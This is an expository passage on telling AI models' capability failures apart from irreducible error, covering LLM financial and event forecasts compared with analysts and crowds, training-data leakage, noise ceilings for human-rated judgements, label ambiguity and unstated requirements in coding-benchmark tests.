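The model's error was 40% lower for releases with three shared measures than for those with one, but the analysts' error was also 40% lower, so the ratio between the two did not change. Only the 4% of releases with no shared measures had a noticeably higher ratio. Much of the difference in error also reflects company size, since agreement was higher at large companies. Among small companies, the model's error was 11.4% of the share price with one shared measure and 10.9% with three.

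The results for complicated writing look similar. The study measured readability with the Fog index, which rises with long sentences and long words. For press releases one standard deviation harder to read, the model's error and the gap between model and analysts were each higher by about a quarter of its average, as would happen if those companies were harder for everyone to predict. Longer press releases went with smaller errors, so two plausible measures of complexity had opposite relationships with error.

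Li and colleagues found the same patterns in forecasts one quarter ahead, where errors were smaller. They inferred that the patterns reflect how the model processes information "rather than task difficulty". But some companies are harder to predict than others even over one quarter, so the shorter horizon does not rule out task difficulty as an explanation.

In the study, the model's forecasts were much worse than analysts' forecasts for the same companies. Its average error was 7.6% of the share price, against 4.1% for analysts. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in earnings 49.3% of the time, against 71.1% for analysts. Analysts could also draw on conversations with managers and other sources, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the model's poor use of the press release. de Silva and Thesmar's results suggest that even a good statistical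 forecast from public data would be less accurate than analysts' forecasts one year ahead.

The model's errors were larger when it picked gloomier sentences, and Li and colleagues suggest that it gives negative language too much weight. If so, outcomes should tend to exceed its forecasts when the press release is gloomy. Regressing the signed error on the tone of the whole release, using the same data, would test this. Letting the slope vary with the Fog index would show whether the problem is worse in complicated documents.

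### Signed evidence from other language models

Later studies of language models report the direction of errors as well as their size, but don't test whether the direction depends on complexity. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared models' earnings forecasts, based on companies' regulatory filings, with the range of analysts' forecasts. On average the models' forecasts ranked at the 43rd percentile, slightly below the median analyst. That average combines large disagreements in both directions, since 35% of the models' forecasts were below every analyst's and 24% were above. The strongest models beat the median individual analyst 40–43% of the time.

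Anchoring the models on the analysts' consensus brought their forecasts closer to the analysts' but further from actual earnings. If the models received the consensus in addition to the same filing, the larger error was a capability failure, because an ideal forecaster could have ignored the consensus. The percentiles show only whether models are more or less optimistic than analysts. Since analysts tend to be too optimistic, a model below the analysts' median may still be too optimistic.

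The clearest signed results on real companies concern share returns. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the next week, repeating this in 1,283 contests. It ranked recent winners higher, although they tended to do worse afterwards. Gao and colleagues found similar extrapolation in Qwen3-32B's forecasts of monthly returns. The most effective of several prompts reduced that extrapolation by about 30%.

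In a separate test on 500 stock-months, GPT-4o predicted an average monthly return of 2.0%, while the actual average was 1.12%. Yet 19% of returns were above the model's 90th-percentile forecast, when only 10% should have been. A single number for "optimism" would be misleading, because the forecasts were too high on average but too low for the best returns.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tests for bias without waiting for outcomes. Each model estimates the probability that a venture succeeds and, separately, the probability that it fails. The two should add up to 100%, so systematic departures indicate bias. Of 16 models, 14 leaned towards optimism and two Anthropic models towards pessimism. However, the method can miss a bias that raises one answer as much as it lowers the other. If the true chances were even, a model that gave 70% for success and 30% for failure would be biased, but its answers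 would still add up to 100%.

### How signed tests mislead

A forecaster whose answers vary at random around the best forecast will pass most signed tests, because the variation is unrelated to any fact in the input. Regressing the signed error on the forecast partly solves this problem. If the best forecasts have variance 1 across companies and the random variation has variance 0.25, the slope is −0.2, since unusually high forecasts are partly high by chance. With a language model, the evaluator can also repeat the question and measure the variation directly.

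Opposite biases can cancel, leaving a slope near zero across all companies. For example, a model might give too much weight to rising sales at retailers and too little at manufacturers. Splitting the sample reveals these biases only if the evaluator thinks of the right split, and trying many splits will eventually produce a statistically significant slope by chance.

A shock that hits many companies at once can make forecasts look biased. If an unforeseeable recession lowers profits everywhere, almost every forecast for that year will be too high. If complex companies depend more on foreign suppliers and the shock disrupts trade, the apparent optimism will also grow with complexity. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model played the part of finance chiefs answering a quarterly business survey. Just before a crisis, the model's optimism did not fall from the preceding quarters, even with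 web search. The real executives, who had little warning, were no less optimistic either. The errors in that quarter would look like optimistic bias even if both the model and the executives had used the available information well.

Adding more companies does little to solve this problem. If errors in the same year have a correlation of 0.2, the average error of 1,000 companies has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 if the errors were independent. Adding more years helps much more. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had 34 years of data, while Li and colleagues' releases cover only two. In the 34-year data, analysts were most optimistic during the internet bubble and the financial crisis, but they were also optimistic on average over the whole period. The study's standard errors allow for forecast errors that stay correlated for 12 months, but successive two-year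 forecasts overlap for longer, so the evidence for two-year forecasts is somewhat weaker than reported.

### Knowledge of later events

A language model's training data may include the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. On 28 July 2020, a headline reported that Kodak's shares had tripled after a government loan to make drug ingredients. The next day's news reported a further rise of 318%. A model trained on both reports can reproduce the further rise from its training data instead of forecasting it.

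Such leakage shrinks the signed error without improving the model's reasoning. Suppose a forecast gives weight w to the remembered outcome and 1 − w to the model's genuine forecast. This multiplies the signed error, and every slope in a signed test, by 1 − w. If the genuine slope is 0.5 everywhere, but w is 0.6 for famous companies and 0.1 for obscure ones, the measured slopes are 0.2 and 0.45. If the obscure companies are also the complex ones, the model's reasoning will seem to get worse with complexity, even though only its memory of the outcomes does.

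Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure how familiar a text is to a model from the probabilities the model assigns to the least likely 20% of the text's words. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer very unlikely words. They then test whether the model's predictions are more closely related to outcomes when the text is familiar.

With Meta's Llama 3.3 and news headlines, a prediction one standard deviation more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher. This difference was 0.077 points larger when familiarity was one standard deviation above average. The test also showed signs of memory when the model predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of earnings calls. With the older Llama 2, familiarity no longer made a significant difference on news from after that model's release. This makes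 it less likely that familiarity mattered only because familiar text is formulaic and describes events with predictable consequences.

Leakage also affects forecasts of the wider economy. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether false dates in the prompt changed models' forecasts, and none of the models passed.

Removing company names and dates, as Chen and colleagues did, makes recall harder but also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. Li and colleagues instead used press releases from the year before and the year after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended. The model's average error was 7.1% of the share price for the earlier releases and 8.1% for the later ones, but the analysts' error rose in the same proportion, so there is little sign that the model had remembered the earlier outcomes. This is a weak check, because results due a year after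 the earlier releases would usually have come out after the training data ended. Using only outcomes from after a model's release is safer, but for most models that leaves only a year or two of data, which a single economic shock can dominate.

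## Forecasts of real events compared with human crowds

Evaluators usually compare a model's earnings forecasts with those of professional analysts. For elections, wars and other public events, they can compare the model with a crowd of people who forecast the same events.

If people forecast many events more accurately than a model with the same information, better forecasts were possible from that information, and the gap is a capability failure. If the people do no better, the events may be unpredictable, or the people and the model may be making the same mistakes. The human score is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible.

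### The Brier score

For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event cannot expect a score of zero. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

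A score of 0.21 is therefore the best achievable for some events and terrible for others, so scores are comparable only on the same questions. When two forecasters answer the same questions from the same information, the irreducible part of their expected scores is equal and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Two human crowds can also score differently on the same questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16 American elections. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. On the day before the vote, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the market had 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Sixteen races on the same day are too few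 to show that the superforecasters were better forecasters. But an evaluator who had only the market's prices could easily have mistaken 0.101 for the best achievable score.

### Three models and the Metaculus crowd

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared language models with users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The test used 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025, each with at least 20 human forecasters. The crowd's forecast was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight. Each model received a question's title and background and replied with a single probability.

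| | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions without suspected leaks | Average overestimate of "yes", percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 | 11.8 |

The best model, Claude Sonnet, scored 0.077 worse than the crowd, a difference of nearly half its total score. If the model and the crowd had forecast at the same time with the same information, at least that much of the model's error would have been avoidable, apart from chance, because the crowd's expected score cannot be lower than the irreducible error. The remaining 0.084 could be irreducible or include mistakes that the crowd also made.

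But the models and the crowd did not have equal information or timing. The models answered in 2025 from memory, without web search, and the prompt did not mention a date. The crowd could follow the news while each question was open. Spiro does not say when in a question's life the crowd's forecast was made, and a forecast from the last week is much easier than one from six months earlier. The prompt also told the models not to explain their reasoning, so better prompting might have closed some of the gap.

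On other questions, the models had the advantage, because their training data may have included the outcome. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Without these, the difference between Claude and the crowd grows to 0.112. But this rule removes questions because the models answered them well, so it also removes easy ones. The published averages imply that the crowd scored about 0.04 on the flagged questions, much better than on the rest. So neither 0.077 nor 0.112 is a good measure of how badly the models processed their input.

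The models' overestimates of "yes" are better evidence of a capability failure. Even without news, irreducible errors would roughly average out over hundreds of questions. If the questions were independent, chance would typically produce an average error of less than two percentage points, but the models' averages were between 7 and 14 points.

### Why forecasters make the same errors

Spiro's main finding is that the three models' signed errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models work like "a single oracle with noise". Averaging such models therefore improves forecasts less than averaging independent ones would. By the standard formula, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

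The correlation is only weak evidence of a shared defect, because all forecasters' errors depend on the same outcome. If everyone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all have the same large error, however well they reasoned.

Suppose two people forecast events that are really coin tosses. For each event, each of them tosses a private coin to choose between answering 23% and 77%. Their mistakes are unrelated, but their signed errors have a correlation of

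0.25 / (0.25 + 0.27²) = 0.77,

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcome and 0.27 is the distance of each answer from the correct 50%. Two perfect forecasters would both answer 50% every time, and their errors would have a correlation of 1.

Unpredictable outcomes probably explain only part of the correlation between the models' errors. The published figures imply an average covariance of about 0.125 between two models' errors. Unpredictability contributes the irreducible part of the Brier score to this covariance, and that part is probably no more than the crowd's own score of 0.084. If so, at least about a third of the covariance must come from something else, leaving aside leaked outcomes. The cause could be a shared fault in reasoning, or it could be that all three models lacked the same news.

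Spiro contrasts the correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The correlation depends on how unpredictable the questions are, so a fair comparison would need the errors of individual people on these 568 questions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that human and model errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. Prompting models, for example, to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently remove them. The reduction is hard to interpret because adding random variation to a model's forecasts would also lower the correlation.

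Some of the overlap may come from biases that models learned from human writing. Spiro found that on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" in the same subject areas as the models (correlation 0.87). The resemblance disappeared on later questions, but with only five subject areas, both results could be due to chance. If people and models do share biases, equal scores would be especially weak evidence that the remaining error is irreducible.

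### False memories

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for a specific source of forecast errors. They asked four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 Polymarket questions on past events. The models had no web access and had to state the outcome if they could recall it. Each answer fell into one of four groups: correct, correct with factual errors in the supporting details, wrong, or no memory. An answer in the second group might correctly say that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but give the wrong date for the ceremony.

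The models then forecast other events. For each new question, Bhaskara and colleagues found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well each model had remembered them. Forecasts were worst where the model had misremembered similar events. Compared with a model whose ten memories were all correct apart from some details, a model with ten wrong memories would have a squared error about 0.20 higher, and a model with no memories of the ten events would have one 0.07 higher. The link between recall and forecasting disappeared when the researchers replaced the similar questions with unrelated past ones.

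This points to a capability failure because the analysis compares models on the same question, which holds predictability constant. When one model does unusually badly on a question that others handle better with the same prompt, its extra error was avoidable.

The results do not show that false memories cause the bad forecasts. A model trained on little data about a subject may misremember past events and also forecast new ones badly. Researchers could test whether false memories are the cause by correcting them in the prompt and asking for the forecast again. For questions that were still open, Bhaskara and colleagues also had to measure each forecast's distance from the market price instead of from the outcome, and a forecast that differs from the market price may turn out to be right.

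### The current gap with the best human forecasters

The models in Spiro's study are old, and leading AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Metaculus runs tournaments in which the ten best bots compete as a team against ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Most bots combine one or more language models with news searches. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The table combines figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

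| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was 0.3%, well within the range of chance. But either side could still have a small advantage, since the spring interval allows for a difference of nearly 5%.

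The best individual people were still ahead of the bots. In the summer tournament, professionals took the top four places when people and bots competed individually, although they had taken nine of the top ten in spring. Comparing one model with a human team can therefore make the model look worse than it would against most individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised this objection to ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. It matters for deciding whether a model can match a person, but not whether an error was avoidable, because a team's forecast also shows what the available information supports.

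In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which are often about one-off events.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, disputes this conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The institute had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer AI systems, and it acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time.

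Good Judgment also objects that the benchmark showed models the market's prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system can match the market by copying it, without forecasting anything itself. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the prices they received, and none did better by more than chance could explain, given the number of forecasters the benchmark tested. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence that AI has caught up, because its people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time.

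Neither benchmark breaks down its results by complexity. In the spring tournament, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions (3.5 points) but worse on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). Only nine questions were multiple-choice, and Metaculus advises against putting much weight on these differences.

The best evidence of a larger gap on complex questions comes from conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These require a forecaster to consider how two events are related. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The answers may be less predictable, but the systems also seemed to misunderstand what conditional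 questions mean, which would be a capability failure. In November 2026, experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters on these questions. The size of the gap is uncertain, and they expected better measurements within a few months.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the people and the model need the same information. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. Supplying a model with news is fairer than making it answer from memory, but the model may use the news badly. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested models with up to ten news excerpts from before each question opened. The excerpts improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Brier score from 0.28 to 0.22 on sports but worsened it from 0.25 to 0.29 on technology, although each subject had only 25 questions. In one case, the news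 led a model to confuse an academic programme called MATS with the Mid-America Trucking Show, which turned a correct forecast into a wrong one. Such errors are capability failures, as are those caused by irrelevant text in long documents.

The AI and the human crowd also need to forecast on the same date, before anyone knows the outcome. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites leaked outcomes as a reason to distrust studies that claim AI matches superforecasters on past events.

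Forecasters need enough time to do their best work. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters in the ForecastBench comparison worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Metaculus gave its professionals three days per question and let them see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, so their information was at most slightly newer than the professionals'.

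Evaluators have to choose the experts before they see the results. If 100 people guess the outcomes of 16 coin tosses, at least one of them has about a two-in-three chance of getting 13 or more right. Anyone who then chose that person as the human reference would conclude that coin tosses are predictable and that a model with eight correct guesses had failed. The same applies to choosing the best bots, so Metaculus picked its bot team by performance on questions outside the comparison with the professionals.

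## Judgements on which experts disagree

Unlike an election forecast, a judgement about how safe a street looks or which of two research proposals is more promising cannot be checked against a later event, so evaluators score a model's answers against people's opinions. A model can then lose marks because it judges badly, because reasonable people disagree on the question, or because some of the raters were careless.

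### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Suppose k people rate each of many photographs. Write one person's rating as t + e, where t is the average rating that a very large group of similar people would give the photograph, and e is that person's departure from it. Let t have variance T across photographs, and let e have variance E and be independent from person to person. The average of the k ratings then has variance T + E/k. Its *reliability* is the share of this variance that comes from real differences between photographs:

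R = T / (T + E/k).

An ideal predictor would answer t every time. Its covariance with the average rating is T, so its correlation with the average rating is

T / √(T × (T + E/k)) = √R.

A predictor's correlation with the average rating is its correlation with t multiplied by √R, where R is the reliability. The noise ceiling for correlations is therefore √R. If the reliability is 0.5, even the ideal predictor reaches a correlation of only about 0.71.

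To estimate R, evaluators often split each photograph's raters at random into two groups and correlate the two groups' averages. This correlation, r, is the reliability of half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of all the raters, R = 2r/(1 + r).

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, use √R alongside a lower benchmark, the *leave-one-out ceiling*. They correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then average these correlations. The result describes a typical rater, whose answers include personal departures from the general view. It is roughly √R₁ × √R₍ₖ₋₁₎, where R₁ is the reliability of a single rating and R₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the reliability of the average of the others. Because R₁ is often small, a model can beat the typical rater and still be far from ideal.

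Wan and colleagues asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each of 316 physical attributes, such as a chiselled jawline. For women and non-binary people, 16 language models mostly correlated with the average rating about as well as the typical rater did, or better. The models may still have missed some of the information in the ratings.

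### How safe a street looks

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a system that describes street photographs in words and sorts the descriptions into low, neutral and high perceived risk. To check it, they collected 3,669 ratings on a five-point scale for 494 photographs of Huddersfield, England. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

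The correlation between half-groups of raters was 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525. Parkinson and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.737, but the square root of the reliability, which sets the ceiling, is 0.725. The system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, which is 35% of the reported ceiling and 36% of the corrected one.

Part of the shortfall arises because the system can give only three answers, so it cannot reproduce a continuous scale even if it always picks the right class. If the true ratings follow a normal curve and each class covers a third of them, the highest possible correlation falls to about 0.65. The system's correlation is 40% of that maximum.

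The system's result of 0.262 is poor by the standard of an ideal predictor but close to what one person achieves. Based on the reliability estimates, a typical rater's correlation with the average of the others is between 0.25 and 0.29, depending on how many ratings one assumes per photograph (most had about five, but 16 had about 64). The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some people rate every street more harshly than others do, which adds noise to the averages without lowering their own correlations.

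Parkinson and colleagues then tested a second version that had scored 44% higher on a benchmark of 49 photographs. Its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.250, no higher than the first version's. They suggest that two different systems would reach the same accuracy if the same external constraint limited both. Noisy ratings cannot be that constraint, because both systems were far below the ceiling.

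The two versions' predictions also had a correlation of only 0.155 with each other, so they were picking up different things. Adding their standardised predictions together would give a correlation of

(0.262 + 0.250) / √(2 + 2 × 0.155) = 0.34

with the average ratings. That is about 46% of the ceiling, from the same photographs and without any new training. At least this much of each version's error was therefore a capability failure. Parkinson and colleagues' other explanation, that the 49 training photographs came from a different country and a different kind of camera, fits the results better. Some of the remaining gap could still be missing information, since local people may recognise a street and know its reputation.

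### Emotional reactions to pictures

Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, asked models to predict how strongly pictures would make an average person feel various emotions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. The researchers compared its correlations with human ratings to the agreement between two halves of the raters, using the 480 AI-generated images in the LAI-GAI library and 692 photographs from the IAPS library. About 50 to 70 people rated each picture.

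Agreement between half-groups is lower than the ceiling for an ideal predictor, because both halves contain noise. The last two columns of the table show the square root of that agreement after the Spearman–Brown correction, which makes them comparable with the street-safety study.

| Rating | Model's correlation | Agreement between halves of the raters | Model as share of that agreement | Ceiling for an ideal predictor | Model as share of the ceiling |
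|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust, LAI-GAI | 0.96 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Joy, LAI-GAI | 0.95 | 0.97 | 98% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Excitement, LAI-GAI | 0.63 | 0.94 | 67% | 0.98 | 64% |
| Arousal, LAI-GAI | 0.39 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.90 | 43% |
| Disgust, IAPS | 0.86 | 0.97 | 89% | 0.99 | 87% |
| Surprise, IAPS | 0.59 | 0.92 | 65% | 0.98 | 60% |
| Arousal, IAPS | 0.58 | 0.85 | 68% | 0.96 | 61% |
| Street safety | 0.26 | 0.36 | 74% | 0.72 | 36% |

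The street-safety system would seem to do better than Gemini does on arousal by the lower standard, but it does worse by the stricter one. So a "percentage of the ceiling" means little unless readers know which ceiling the study used.

Gemini has almost no room to improve its correlation for disgust and joy in the AI-generated images. It has more room for arousal, meaning how stimulated or alert a picture makes people feel. People agree less about arousal than about disgust, but there are so many raters that the average is still reliable enough for an ideal predictor to reach a correlation of 0.90 or more. Label noise therefore explains little of the gap for arousal.

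Some of the gap was clearly avoidable, since InternVL 3.5 8B, a much smaller open model, reached 0.56 on arousal in the AI-generated images, where Gemini reached 0.39. The rest could be due to poor judgement or missing information. Nowicki and colleagues point out that "arousal" mixes several things, including physical activation, attention and energy. If the raters shared an understanding of the word that the prompt's short definition did not convey, a few example ratings might help. The study did not include example ratings, but 13 changes to the prompt's wording barely affected the average correlations for two other models.

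A model's ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings while being consistently too high or too low, because adding two points to every rating doesn't change the correlation. Gemini's arousal ratings for the IAPS photographs differed from the human averages by an average of 1.65 points on a nine-point scale.

These ceilings apply to predictions of the average opinion. Disagreement between individuals might be partly predictable for a model that knows who is rating. Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each rater's age, gender, country and mood before seeing the picture. Predictions of arousal improved slightly, but the effects on predictions of other emotions were inconsistent, and giving the models only age, gender and country often made predictions worse. These two models could not explain the disagreement, but this small trial does not show that it is irreducible.

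### Choosing between research proposals

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether models share experts' judgement about proposals for AI safety research. Models choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs, and their choices are compared with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, so the model covered

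(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 37%

of the range between guessing and human performance.

This percentage is very uncertain. With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so even if the human figure were exact, the model could have covered anything from none of the range to 74% of it. Picking the best of several models also favours lucky ones. If ten models guessed independently, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would get 55 or more of the 92 pairs right.

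The gap between the model and humans is better established. It is 17 percentage points, which is about 2.5 times its standard error if the human estimate is also based on about 92 judgements. If the humans saw the same proposals as the model, the model's extra errors are due to its limited ability.

The 77% may be a typical rater's score, which an ideal predictor could beat. Suppose each expert independently picks the generally preferred proposal with probability q, and two experts agree 77% of the time. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77, so q is about 0.87. A model that always picked the generally preferred proposal would match a single expert's label about 87% of the time. A score of 60% would then be only 27% of the way from chance (50%) to 87%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so 87% is only an illustration.

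Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two models scored near chance. All three are stronger than their predecessors at many other tasks, so either general ability does not carry over to this kind of judgement or the earlier 60% was partly luck.

Guessing often produces a score slightly below 50%. A score of 36 or fewer out of 92 would be harder to explain by chance and would suggest that the model tended to prefer the proposals that experts rejected. Such a model would be detecting a real difference between the proposals but weighing it in the opposite way to the experts. The experts could also be wrong. Checking this would require carrying out the proposed research, and about 370 pairs would be needed just to narrow the confidence interval to five percentage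 points either side.

### Ambiguity and careless labels

Many datasets have far fewer than 50 raters per item, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. Imagine a comment that 70% of people would call angry and 30% would call sad. If the answer key is one randomly chosen person's opinion, the best answer, "angry", is wrong 30% of the time. If the key is the majority view of 25 people, the same answer is wrong only about 2% of the time. The comment is equally ambiguous in both cases, but the scoring method changes the lowest achievable error rate.

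An evaluator with only three labels for this comment will, on average, underestimate its ambiguity. All three people agree 37% of the time, which makes the comment look clear. Otherwise they split two to one. The minority's share of the labels therefore averages 21%, while the true figure is 30%.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a large set of short texts with an average of 3.4 labellers each. A publicly available classifier sorted the texts into seven categories and disagreed with a randomly chosen labeller 38.8% of the time. Inoshita then estimated how much of this error no classifier could avoid.

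Based on simple vote shares, about 52% of the classifier's error appeared irreducible. Adjusting for careless labelling lowered the figure to about 38%, while two methods that correct for the small number of labellers gave figures between 90% and 103%. Irreducible error is the lowest error a classifier can achieve without having seen the test labels, so a share above 100% means that the estimate is too high or that the classifier had seen them. Depending on the method, the classifier appears to have plenty of room for improvement, or little to none.

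The adjustment for carelessness relies on knowing who gave each label. Someone who often disagrees with others on texts that everyone else finds clear is probably careless, whereas careful people also disagree about ambiguous texts. Inoshita assumed that each labeller sometimes answers at random and estimated how often. In a set of texts labelled for irony, the estimated rate was 26%. Estimates of the minimum error for irony ranged from 21% to 26% before the adjustment. The most cautious estimate afterwards was 14%, about the same as for offensive language.

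Careless labels and ambiguous texts both limit the score a model can reach. Relabelling can correct a careless label, but relabelling an ambiguous text only confirms that people disagree. Expert review can tell the two problems apart more directly, but it is slower.

The statistical separation of carelessness from ambiguity is imperfect. Each text had so few labels that Inoshita could not fully distinguish the effect of removing carelessness from the tendency of small samples to hide ambiguity. The adjustment for carelessness lowered the estimated minimum error under the simplest method but raised it under the others. It also treats mistakes as random, so if many labellers misread the instructions in the same way, it counts their mistakes as ambiguity.

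Inoshita's only firm conclusion is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. This is the lowest estimate from any method or setting in the study, and it applies when the classifier is scored against one randomly chosen labeller. It still depends on careless mistakes being random.

### Does disagreement among models reveal ambiguity?

Human labels are expensive, so researchers might instead ask several models and treat their disagreement as a sign that a text is ambiguous. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) provide a test of this idea in *Same Text, Different Numbers*. They gave seven models from different companies the question-and-answer parts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with analysts. The models scored each call on 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk.

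The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for the share of words that were specific, such as names, dates and sums of money. This measure should have involved little interpretation, and the prompt gave the rule for calculating it. The models' total word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. Using the true counts raised the correlation to 0.47, so much of the disagreement about this measure came from bad counting rather than ambiguity.

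In other cases, the models read the text the same way but applied different definitions. When managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model scored political risk at 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but scored the risk at zero. The models' stated confidence did not help identify reliable scores. When both models in a pair reported high confidence, their average correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than the average for all calls.

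Boustanifar and Mansouri then checked whether disagreement among the models predicted disagreement among people. If the models disagreed because the managers were ambiguous, analysts' forecasts should have differed more after the calls that divided the models. But the models' disagreement had no significant relationship with the spread of analysts' forecasts in the next quarter, or with the size of their errors. It also did not predict three signs of disagreement among investors: trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

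Disagreement among models is therefore poor evidence that a text is ambiguous, although the study does not rule out a connection. The researchers averaged disagreement over all 13 measures, including the one with the faulty word counts, which could have hidden a link for some of the others. They also controlled for how much analysts had disagreed before the call, which may have removed the effect of companies that are always hard to understand. And analysts can agree about what a manager said but disagree about next year's profits. A more direct test would be to have several people score the same transcripts on the same measures, and check whether they disagree about the same calls as the models.

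## Audits of the hardest coding problems

Coding benchmarks grade programs by running them, so they do not need raters, whose opinions may differ. But people decide what the tests require, and a test can require something the task never mentioned, so a model can fail even if it programs well. OpenAI, which also uses coding scores in its safety decisions, found many such cases when it audited two widely used benchmarks in 2026.

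### How hidden tests demand unstated details

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a user's bug report or feature request. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it was before the developers resolved the issue, and writes its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model is not shown. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other checks that existing features still work. The model gets credit only if its fix passes every test.

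The developers wrote most of the tests in the first set to confirm their own fix, so the tests may reject other correct fixes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue was a request to stop a date field from crashing when someone submitted a very large year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. A fix that returns whatever the user submitted, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

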